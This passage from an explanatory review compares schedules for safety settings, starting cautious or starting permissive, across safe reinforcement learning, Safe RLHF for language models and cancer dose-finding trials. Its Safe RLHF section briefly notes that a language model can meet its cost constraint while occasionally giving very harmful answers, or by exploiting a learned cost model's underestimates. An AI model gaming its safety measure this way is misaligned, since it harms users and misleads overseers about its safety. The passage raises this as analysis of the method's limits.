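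Starting the weight too high also has a drawback, because it slows learning of the task. Stooke and colleagues divide the learner's objective by 1 + λ so that a large weight doesn't cause huge changes to the policy, as SiLRI does with its weight on imitation. At λ = 99, reward has only 1% of the total weight. A learner that starts with this weight is safe only if it can find safe behaviour, and it learns almost nothing about the task until the weight comes down.

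None of these works varies the initial multiplier while keeping everything else the same. SafePILCO comes closest by comparing starting weights of 5 and 10, but it uses a different update rule and a check that blocks unsafe policies.

There is more evidence on whether the weight should change at all. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with many different fixed weights and plotted reward and cost. Performance was highly sensitive to the weight, and the best value followed no general pattern across tasks. Automatic updates matched the best fixed weight and sometimes beat it, which they attribute to learning taking a very different course when the weight changes. They also found that PID control reduces oscillation but needs careful tuning. If an adaptive weight can beat the best fixed one, then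 the weights used during training affect the final policy, so a high starting weight could help or hurt.

The weight can also affect which designs a learner's model predicts accurately. Om, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization*, search for the best design when each trial reveals only a score and the size of any constraint violations. They rank past trials by score minus λ times the total violation, and higher-ranked trials count for more in training their prediction models. Suppose one design scores 10 with a violation of 2, and another scores 8 with none. At λ = 0.5 the first design ranks higher, with 9 against 8, but at λ = 2 it drops to 6 and ranks lower. A high weight therefore focuses the models on feasible designs, which may make them less accurate on infeasible ones. Adjusting λ early would be risky here,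 because the search begins with only 200 trials in up to 200 dimensions and the predictions of violations are still poor.

### A weight that rises and falls without a schedule

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* shows how a multiplier behaves over a very short learning period. Its learner is a neural network that no longer changes. The network adapts to a new task only through the record of what has happened so far, over 10 to 50 episodes. A method called A-Lag adds a safety weight, which makes an action less likely the more immediate cost the network predicts for it:

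new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

The weight starts at 0 in every new task. After each episode it changes in proportion to the difference between the episode's cost and the budget, up to a maximum that the researchers set beforehand on training tasks.

On those training tasks, the average weight peaked at 25 to 46% of its maximum and then declined slowly. The peak came within the first three episodes in the navigation and running tasks, and around the tenth in a grid world with a hidden goal. This pattern came from the costs rather than a schedule. Costs are high at first because the learner doesn't yet know where the hazards are or how fast it may run, and they fall as it finds out. After the first few episodes, the weight follows much the same course as a cautious start that relaxes, but it doesn't protect the learner in the first episode.

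To measure the effect of the multiplier, the paper tested the same networks on new tasks with a weight of 0, a fixed weight and the adaptive weight. For the fixed weight, it used the value with the fewest violations on training tasks among those that did not clearly lower the reward. No value met this condition in CarGoal, so it used the closest one. The table gives the share of episodes over budget.

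| Task | λ = 0 | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 20.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 18.2% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive weight slightly reduced violations on every task compared with no weight. It did better than the fixed weight on three tasks, tied on one and did worse on the four-legged Ant, where the fixed weight of 10 was higher than the average adaptive one. On Ant, the adaptive weight also made violations rarer but larger, raising the average excess cost per episode from 1.56 to 2.23. Only the fixed weights protect the first episode, but they also differ in size from the adaptive one, so we can't tell from the table whether starting high is better. A comparison with an adaptive weight that starts at its usual peak would help test this.

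In the fixed-weight tests on the two navigation tasks, increasing the weight sometimes increased the violation rate, which is another case where more caution did not mean more safety. The paper's cost prediction covers only the next step, so a heavily penalised learner may avoid a small immediate cost and run into a larger one later.

### Safe RLHF: a multiplier for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the multiplier to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback trains one score on people's preferences between answers, which mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In Safe RLHF, people judge the two qualities separately. One model learns a reward for helpfulness, and another learns a cost that is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost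 below a limit.

The multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + step × λ × (average cost − limit)

This keeps λ positive, but the starting value matters more than under the plain rule. If the step size is 0.1 and the cost is 2 over the limit, a weight of 1 rises by 22%, to 1.22, while a weight of 0.1 rises by only 2%, to 0.102. A weight that starts very low therefore takes a long time to respond, and one that starts at zero would never move.

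Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca in three rounds, collecting new prompts and judgements between rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. The new data contributed to this improvement, so it isn't due to the multiplier alone. A separate comparison with fixed weights is better evidence about the multiplier. Very high and very low fixed weights improved either safety or helpfulness but worsened the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adaptive weight. This comparison, like the others between fixed and adaptive weights, doesn't test the starting value.

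As with the robots in Safety Gym, the constraint covers only the average cost, so a model can meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. The cost is also a learned estimate, so a model can meet the constraint with answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

Violations during training received less attention because a harmful answer reaches nobody if the researchers keep the model private. These violations matter if the model learns from real users, and a barrier method such as that of Chen and colleagues may then be safer.

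## Cancer dose-finding trials: raising the accepted risk of overdose

In a phase I cancer trial, the violations during learning are severe side effects in patients. Doctors give a new drug to people for the first time and look for the highest tolerable dose, on the assumption that higher doses are both more effective and more toxic. The patients usually have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments, so too low a dose also harms them. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 460 such trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment.

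The trial aims to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, have an unacceptable side effect called a dose-limiting toxicity. Most trials have only a few dozen patients, and the results so far determine the next patient's dose.

### A set chance of exceeding the maximum

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced escalation with overdose control (EWOC) in 1998. A statistical model relates dose to the probability of toxicity, and each result updates a probability distribution for the MTD. The next patient receives the dose x for which

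P(MTD < x, given the data so far) = α

The number α is called the feasibility bound. At α = 0.25, the dose has a 25% chance of being above the MTD, according to the model. The first patient receives the lowest dose, and if that patient has a toxicity, the method's designers recommend stopping the trial.

The bound α also expresses how much worse an overdose is than an underdose. EWOC's dose is the best choice if exceeding the MTD by 10 mg is (1 − α)/α times as bad as falling short by 10 mg. This ratio is 9 at α = 0.10, 3 at 0.25 and 1 at 0.5. Even at the MTD, only the target share of patients have a toxicity, so an α of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the patients will have one.

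Suppose the model estimates the MTD at 100 mg with a standard deviation of 20 mg, and the distribution is normal. A bound of 0.25 gives a dose of 86.5 mg, which amounts to a confidence margin of 0.67 standard deviations. The dose can then rise in two ways:

- If more data cut the standard deviation to 10 mg and leave the estimate unchanged, the same bound gives 93.3 mg.
- If the designer raises the bound to 0.5, the dose is 100 mg whether the standard deviation is 10 or 20.

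The first increase comes from learning and the second from a choice to accept more risk. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) cites a proof that, if the model is right, learning alone is sufficient with enough patients, because doses chosen under a fixed bound on the probability of overdose converge to the true MTD. But a trial of 30 or 40 patients may end long before the doses converge.

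### Who raised the bound, and by how much

Diniz, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2019), in *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses for model based designs*, credit Babb, Rogatko and Zacks with the fixed bound of 0.25, and Babb and Rogatko with the idea of raising it from 0.25 to 0.5. In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777, the bound started at 0.3 and rose in small steps to 0.5. In a later trial of ABR-217620, it stayed at 0.25 for the first nine patients, then rose by 0.05 with each new patient until it reached 0.5.

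Tighiouart and Rogatko explain that uncertainty about the MTD is high at first, so a small α protects patients from doses far above it. As uncertainty falls, such doses become less likely, so α can rise. However, a fixed α already accounts for falling uncertainty, as the example shows, so this argument alone doesn't justify raising α.

In the R115777 trial, uncertainty fell only moderately. Before the first patient, the model gave every MTD from 60 to 600 mg/m² (milligrams per square metre of body surface) equal probability. After 33 patients, the 95% interval was 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m², about a quarter narrower than at the start. With the bound at 0.5, the next dose was 328 mg/m². By a rough normal approximation, the original bound of 0.3 would have given a dose near 280 mg/m², so raising the bound added almost 50 mg/m².

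A better argument for a low starting bound is that it limits the first dose increase. If every MTD in the range is equally likely at first, the second patient's dose lies a fraction α of the way up the range. For the drug 5-fluorouracil, with a range of 140 to 425 mg/m², the dose rises from 140 to 211 at α = 0.25 but only to 169 at α = 0.10. Clinicians may consider the larger increase too risky after a single patient.

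### A higher dose just after a toxic reaction

With a rising bound, the trial design can recommend a higher dose immediately after a patient has had a toxicity, which statisticians call incoherent escalation. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that this can't happen with a fixed bound. A toxicity shifts the whole distribution for the MTD towards lower doses, so the dose at any given α falls or stays the same.

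If α rises just after a toxicity, the rise can cancel the dose reduction that the toxicity would have caused. Suppose the patient who received 86.5 mg has a toxicity, and the estimate falls to 98 mg with a standard deviation of 19. At a bound of 0.25, the next dose would be 85.2 mg. If the schedule raises the bound to 0.30, the next dose would be 88.0 mg, which is higher than the dose that caused the toxicity.

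Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, proved that a large enough rise in the bound can increase the next dose even after a toxicity, then measured how large the rise must be. He simulated 5-fluorouracil trials at a bound of 0.25. After each patient, he calculated the smallest bound that would increase the next dose if that patient had had a toxicity. In one trial, this bound was 0.50 after the second patient, 0.35 after the tenth and 0.29 after the fortieth. Over 100 trials, the average after the fortieth patient was 0.32.

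As data accumulate, each new result moves the estimate less, so the required rise shrinks. Raising the bound only after many results are in is therefore more likely to override a toxicity. Strong initial assumptions have the same effect. Under those assumptions, the average was already 0.30 after ten patients. Steps of 0.05, like those in the ABR-217620 trial, can then be enough to override a toxicity.

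### Fixed, scheduled and toxicity-dependent bounds

Wheeler's recommended remedy is to raise the bound only after a patient without a toxicity. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, turned this into a formula:

α = min(0.5, start + (0.5 − start) × s/S)

Here s is the number of patients after the first who had no toxicity, and S is the number needed for the bound to reach 0.5. For a trial of 40 patients with a target toxicity rate of a third, S was set to 12.7 so that the bound would reach 0.5 about halfway through on average. The bound starts at 0.25 and rises by about 0.02 with each patient who has no toxicity. Under this feedback rule, a toxicity leaves the bound unchanged, and the dose then falls only because the estimated MTD falls.

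They compared it with other rules in ten scenarios with different relationships between dose and toxicity, running 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each. Chu, Lin and Shih had proposed one of the schedules, which raises the bound in equal steps until the trial's midpoint. The last column of the table averages the ten scenarios with continuous doses, converted from the published percentages of steps in the bound.

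| Rule for the bound | Start | Incoherent increases per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25 | 0 |
| Schedule from the ABR-217620 trial | 0.25 | 12 |
| Equal steps to the midpoint | 0.10 | 5 |
| Equal steps to the midpoint | 0.25 | 8 |
| Up 0.05 after each patient without a toxicity | 0.10 | 0 |
| Toxicity-dependent formula | 0.10 or 0.25 | 0 |

Incoherent increases were rare and small, averaging 3.5 mg/m² and never exceeding 11 mg/m². When the trials could use only six set doses, the three schedules together produced five incoherent increases in 30,000 trials, though each raised the dose by 50 mg/m². This rarity is compatible with Wheeler's earlier result. He assumed a toxicity after every patient, whereas here a toxicity had to coincide with a step in the bound. Wheeler and colleagues still regard incoherence as a serious ethical problem, and a practical one, since it may discourage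 clinicians from using such designs.

Trials with the fixed bound had the fewest toxicities on average and, with set doses, the fewest patients treated above the MTD. But in the eight scenarios where the MTD was not the lowest available dose, they also had the fewest patients treated at the MTD.

The fixed bound also led to worse final recommendations. Wheeler and colleagues scored accuracy on an index that equals 1 if every trial picks the right dose and penalises a wrong choice by how far its toxicity rate is from the target. With six set doses, every rising bound scored at least 0.90 in five of the ten scenarios, while the fixed bound did so in three. A trial with a fixed bound can recommend the dose it would give the next patient, but this tended to be too low. It can instead recommend the median of the distribution for the MTD, but this tended to be too high and was much less accurate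 in most scenarios. The median may also be well above any dose the trial had tested.

The toxicity-dependent formula was about as accurate as the schedules. The share of patients treated at the MTD was 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher with the equal-step schedule from 0.25 in eight scenarios, so coherence reduced that share very little.

Two of the rules were each tested with starting bounds of 0.10 and 0.25. Few of the robot experiments varied their safety settings in this way. With continuous doses, the lower start led to slightly fewer toxicities and put more patients on the least toxic doses. It made little difference to the share of patients treated close to the target toxicity rate, and errors in the final recommendation were similar for all the rising bounds. Keeping the bound at 0.25 throughout reduced toxicities more than lowering the start did, but it also made the final recommendation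 worse.

A trial with few patients may end while its doses are still too cautious. Diniz and colleagues simulated trials with a bound that rises only after a patient without a toxicity. With 20 patients, the median toxicity rate was below the 33% target for every set of doses they tried. With 40, it reached the target when doses were continuous.

### Does the caution need to change at all?

Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, kept the degree of caution constant and changed the way it enters the choice of dose. Their starting point was the continual reassessment method, an older design that picks the dose whose estimated toxicity rate p is closest to the target. They divide the squared distance from the target by

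pᵃ(1 − p)²⁻ᵃ

and choose the dose with the lowest result. Suppose the target is 0.3 and two doses have estimated rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The squared distances are equal, but at a = 0.5 the results are 0.031 and 0.034, so the patient gets the lower dose. A smaller a makes the rule more cautious. The final recommendation uses the plain squared distance, so the caution applies to the patients in the trial and not to its conclusion.

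Mozgunov and Jaki tested this rule on the same ten scenarios with six set doses. At a = 0.5, it was about as accurate as the schedule from the ABR-217620 trial and caused an average of 12.4 toxicities per 40 patients, compared with almost 13 for the schedule. At a = 0.25, it matched the toxicity-dependent formula on the accuracy index and caused nearly one fewer toxicity. At a = 0.1, it caused about as many toxicities as EWOC with a fixed bound but picked the right dose 16 percentage points more often.

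Constant caution can therefore do at least as well as a rising bound. But the new rule used a statistical model with one unknown parameter, while the EWOC designs used one with two. The unmodified continual reassessment method, which used the same one-parameter model, was among the most accurate designs, so some of the new rule's advantage probably comes from the model.

### Safeguards outside the model

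Some trials limit dose increases with separate rules, whatever the model recommends. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) adds a coherence check at the end of each dose decision and lets the dose rise only one level at a time. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a two-drug combination trial in which neither dose may rise if anyone in the current group of patients has had a toxicity. With such a rule, a rising bound can't cause an incoherent increase.

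Regulators have also asked for such limits. Rogatko and colleagues report that in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a protocol that used EWOC. The agency wanted dose increases capped at 100%, and at 50% after the first moderate side effect. It also ruled out any increase from a dose at which a third or more of patients had a toxicity, even if the model recommended one. The researchers had to use accelerated titration instead, which treats one patient per dose until the first moderate side effect, then treats patients in groups of three with smaller dose increases.

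Rogatko and colleagues later used simulations to compare accelerated titration with EWOC, keeping EWOC's bound fixed at 0.25. EWOC treated a higher proportion of patients near the MTD in every scenario. Accelerated titration was mostly safe, but this depended on the starting dose. When the true MTD was a tenth of the way up the dose range, the versions that started at that dose caused toxicities in nearly half of the patients. Versions that started a hundredth of the way up avoided this problem.

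*Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (2010) tested a design that begins with slow, rule-based dose increases and later switches to choosing doses with a model. The slow stage helped most when the initial distribution for the maximum tolerated dose was wrong. Switching after a quarter to a third of the patients gave enough time to check the model and left enough for faster increases afterwards.

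A cautious start can't correct every error in the model, however. The ABR-217620 trial aimed for a toxicity rate of 20%, and its overall rate was 15.4%. But the model didn't account for the type of cancer. Among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, the rate was 36.4%, while the other 28, who had lung or pancreatic cancer, received doses that were too low.

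## The opposite order: starting permissive and tightening

Several researchers who train learners in simulators, where a violation harms nobody, begin with a loose safety setting and tighten it. They argue that a learner that is too cautious at the start may never discover the behaviour that is both safe and good. A dose-finding trial, by contrast, has to begin cautiously because its first violations harm patients.

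### Learning only from the worst episodes

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case for this order. Instead of the average return over all episodes, its learner maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return of the worst fraction α of episodes. If ten episodes return 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 2 and −4, the ordinary average is 5.3, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the two worst, −1. α therefore acts as a safety setting. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious, and at α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average.

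The standard method runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst fraction α, and adjusts the policy to improve on those. It weights each one by how far its return falls below the best return among them. With α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, the method learns from at most 20 episodes. Discarding the rest wastes data and causes a more serious problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

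They demonstrate it in a simulated maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to 32 in total. The short path to the goal crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the zone. The table gives the test results of three learners, each of which settled on a different behaviour.

| Learned behaviour | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
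|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4 | −63 |
| Long path | 2 | −7 |
| Never reaching the goal | −32 | −32 |

For α = 0.05 the long path is clearly best, yet the standard method learned a policy that never reached the goal. At first about 70% of its training episodes took the short path and 10% the long one. The worst episodes included those with a high toll, so the learner began to avoid the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose as high as 50%. But none of the long-path episodes was among the worst 5%, so the method discarded them all. After about ten batches, the worst 20 episodes were usually ones in which the learner had wandered and lost the full 32 points. Their returns were identical, so they gave no information about which actions were better, and learning stopped.

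### Why the learner stays stuck

A theorem in the same paper shows how hard it is to get out of this trap. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than α. The learner can improve only if a batch happens to contain so few of these episodes that a better one makes it into the worst fraction α. With N episodes per batch, the probability that this happens at least once in n training steps is at most

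n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a batch contains 100 of the identical episodes on average, and escape requires fewer than 20. The exponential is exp(−32), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a million training steps, the chance of escape is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make escape less likely because the share of identical episodes varies less from batch to batch. In the maze, as many as 90% of the episodes in a batch had the same low return.

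The proof assumes that the policy stays the same when the worst episodes give no information. The optimiser in the experiment had momentum, which carries earlier changes forward, but the learner still got stuck.

### From average outcomes to the worst ones

Greenberg and colleagues respond with a schedule that starts at α = 1 and lowers it linearly to the target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, training lasted 250 steps, so α fell from 1 to 0.05 over 200 steps. Halfway through this decline, α was 0.525 and the method learned from the worst 210 of the 400 episodes, so successful episodes still contributed to learning early on.

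The schedule also failed when used alone. While α was high, the learner chose the short path, which has the better average return. By the time α was low enough for the tolls to matter, the learner no longer tried the long path, so it could not learn to choose it. Training first on average return and then switching to the worst episodes also favoured the short path.

The schedule worked only with a sampler that makes hard conditions more common during training. In the maze, the sampler controls how often the guard appears and the average toll. It moves both towards their values in the worst episodes, while 20% of episodes keep the original conditions. The learner can then train on successful attempts in which the guard is unusually dangerous, so the long path looks better than the short one even when α is high. The sampler without the schedule failed in the same way as the standard method.

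The algorithm also gives over-sampled episodes less weight to correct for this. With exact weights, the correction would cancel the effect of over-sampling on the average update, leaving only a reduction in noise. But the experiments kept every weight between 1/5 and 5, so very high tolls could retain some extra influence. This may partly explain why the combination remained cautious.

The combined method, CeSoR, also did well on two other simulated tasks with α = 0.01. In the first, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the other methods'. The standard worst-episode method did worse on this measure than a learner that ignored risk.

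The second task was to decide how many computer servers to run when demand suddenly doubled about once every 72 episodes. The standard method ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when needed. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's cost was 17% lower than the standard method's and 44% lower than that of the learner that ignored risk. Its average cost was only 7% higher than that learner's. On both tasks, removing either the schedule or the sampler made the results worse.

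CeSoR needs at least partial control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator. On a real machine, making hard conditions more common would also make learning more dangerous.

### Other ways out of the trap

A permissive start is one solution, but it has a weakness. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Return Capping* that a learner that begins by maximising its average return may get stuck at the policy it finds if the cautious policy is very different. This happened in the maze without the sampler.

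Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode and cap the high returns. On the short path, an episode without a guard returns about 10. If the cap is around the return of the long path, this lucky episode counts for no more than an episode on the long path, so which path is better depends on the tolls. They prove that the right cap leads to the same best policy as maximising the CVaR. The right cap depends on the best policy, which isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates the cap during training. It also sets a minimum cap slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing, so that learning doesn't stall.

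*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that analyses often overlook the stalling because they assume continuous rewards, which make exact ties unlikely. Its method, CVaR-VaR, adds a second learning signal based on the return that separates the worst fraction α of returns from the rest.

In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) train a learner to decide when to cash in a financial option that pays according to the highest of 20 to 200 asset prices. Their method, DIOS, starts permissive and lowers α from 1 to a target of 0.2 as it learns. It also uses more of the data. The learner's decisions don't affect the prices, so DIOS can learn from what every possible stopping time would have earned in a single simulated price history.

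DIOS had the highest average CVaR in all 24 versions of the problem. In one version it scored 42.0, compared with 32.2 for the standard method, which in three of ten runs learned to stop almost immediately. But CVaR-VaR came very close, scoring 41.9 in that version and 89.375 to DIOS's 89.378 in another. Jeong and Hong's test of DIOS without the schedule also changed how the method estimates the cut-off for the worst outcomes, so it is unclear how much the permissive start contributed.

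Oh, Kim and Yun (2022) provide cleaner evidence for the schedule in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of units in simulated StarCraft battles. The learner predicts a range of returns for each action. At first it judges actions by the best quarter of this range, then gradually moves to the worst quarter. Compared with using the worst quarter throughout, the schedule raised the final win rate in seven of eight scenarios, in one case from 0.2% to 60.7%. In the eighth, neither version won any battles.

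The risk-seeking phase was short, as the whole transition took at most 50,000 of the 8 million training steps. Longer transitions did worse, and judging actions by the best quarter throughout didn't work in any scenario. These results measure wins, not safety, but they suggest that a brief permissive phase can help a learner explore.

### Starting with a loose cost limit

The same argument applies to learners with a cost limit. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with obstacles. A robot that tries to avoid collisions from the start may settle for a long detour, while one that ignores them at first can find a direct route and then adjust it to avoid the obstacles.

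The ESB-CPO algorithm adds an extra safety budget to the limit at each policy update. The budget mainly depends on states the robot reaches after an episode has already exceeded its cost limit. It loosens the limit for updates that make these states less likely and tightens it for updates that make them more likely. The amount of loosening is proportional to a/(1 − a), where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 during training. This factor is 9 at a = 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1.

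Xu and colleagues tested ESB-CPO on four simulated tasks. It matched or beat the other constrained methods on return, and its final cost was within the limit or very close to it. On a task of flying a drone in a circle, ESB-CPO's early costs were almost as high as those of a learner with no cost limit. Removing the shrinking part of the budget considerably lowered the return on two tasks, but also slightly lowered the cost. Some of the higher return with the shrinking part may therefore have come from incurring more cost rather than from better exploration.

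*Safety Modulation* uses a simpler schedule. Its working limit starts at η times the real limit and falls linearly to the real limit. With η = 2 and a real limit of 25, it falls from 50 to 25 over the first 50 epochs, or by 0.5 per epoch. The paper's reasons are that the learner should explore before concentrating on safety and that its early cost predictions are inaccurate.

The second reason is important because of how the method, SMPO, penalises cost. It multiplies the reward by roughly

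1 − 3^(predicted total cost − limit)

With a limit of 25, the multiplier is 0.89 at a predicted cost of 23 and −8 at 27, so an error of a few units in the prediction can turn a good reward into a severe penalty. With a limit of 50, the multiplier is almost exactly 1 in both cases, and the same error barely changes the reward.

On six Safety Gym tasks, SMPO kept its cost close to the limit and earned more reward than the two other methods that roughly stayed within it. The paper also tested SMPO with a constant limit of 25, which mainly reduced the reward early in training on an easier navigation task. On a harder version with more obstacles, the reward was much lower and varied more between runs. This is direct evidence for a permissive start, though it comes from only three runs per version, and a method with a gentler penalty might benefit less.

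The loose phase lasts for 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps, so the average limit over training is 26.9. If the learner used its whole limit, it would take about 18,750 more unsafe steps than with a constant limit of 25. Those extra steps hardly matter in a simulator, but they could destroy a real robot many times over.

### A target that starts at the current cost

A permissive start can also reduce training violations. The ADRC controller, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, doesn't aim for the real limit immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* explains that a large initial gap between cost and limit would cause abrupt changes in the safety weight, followed by overshoot and repeated violations. The target therefore starts at the learner's current cost. If that cost is steady at first, the target after time t is

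limit + (starting cost − limit) × (1 + kt) · exp(−kt)

where k is the tightening speed. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 85 and k = 0.1, the target is 69 at t = 10, 49 at t = 20 and 27 at t = 50.

The paper varied k for two learning algorithms on a task in which a simulated race car drives to a goal. It also removed the moving target for one of the algorithms, PPO. The table gives the share of training episodes that exceeded the real limit and the average training cost.

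| Tightening speed | Violations, PPO | Average cost, PPO | Violations, TRPO | Average cost, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 22.5 | 34% | 20.8 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 21.2 | 29% | 19.0 |
| 0.15 | 53% | 31.4 | 31% | 21.2 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 26.9 | 41% | 23.7 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 34.0 | 39% | 23.4 |
| No moving target | 65% | 36.4 | not reported | not reported |

With PPO, replacing the tightening limit with a constant one doubled the violation rate. The fastest tightening was almost as bad, as expected, because it is nearly the same as a constant limit. Violation rates for the same method vary a lot between this paper's experiments, but the slower speeds did better with both algorithms, so the benefit is less likely to be due to chance.

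The formula is permissive only if the learner's starting cost is over the limit. With a starting cost of 10, the target would rise to 14 at t = 10, 19 at t = 20 and 24 at t = 50. A learner that began with a safe policy would therefore start with a cautious target that gradually relaxes, much like Simmer's rising limit. The paper's argument for starting from what the learner can currently do supports either order.

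### What decides between the two orders

All of these experiments ran in simulators, so the tolls in the maze and the drone's early violations had no real consequences. Most of the experiments evaluated the method mainly by its final policy. The results show that a permissive start can lead to better policies, but not that the improvement would justify the accidents on a real machine. The ADRC experiments are the exception, because they counted violations during training and found fewer.

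Many of the learners also started with an untrained policy, so, as with Simmer, no limit could make their first episodes safe. A strict limit can hold from the first episode only if the learner already has a safe policy to start from or fall back on, as SOOPER does. Without one, it may be better to bring the cost down gradually than to set a limit the learner can't yet meet, which makes the safety weight swing.

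A cautious learner can reach a good policy if a chain of safe policies leads to it, although it may need more time. SafeOpt, for example, can't cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better setting on the other side. The options are then to accept a worse policy or to cross the band somewhere that a crash does no harm.

The maze is different because the long path never enters the guarded zone. The cautious learner took this path in up to half of its training episodes but failed because it discarded the results. It needed to learn from more of its data, which did not require taking more risks. The maze is a good argument against learning only from the worst episodes, but a weaker one against acting cautiously.

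A designer can also combine the two orders. The learner can start permissively in a simulator and tighten until its policy is safe. That policy then becomes the trusted one for a strict start on the real machine. Wendl and colleagues' race car followed the second half of this plan. The plan works only if the policy learned in simulation is cautious enough to stay safe when the real machine behaves differently from the simulator.
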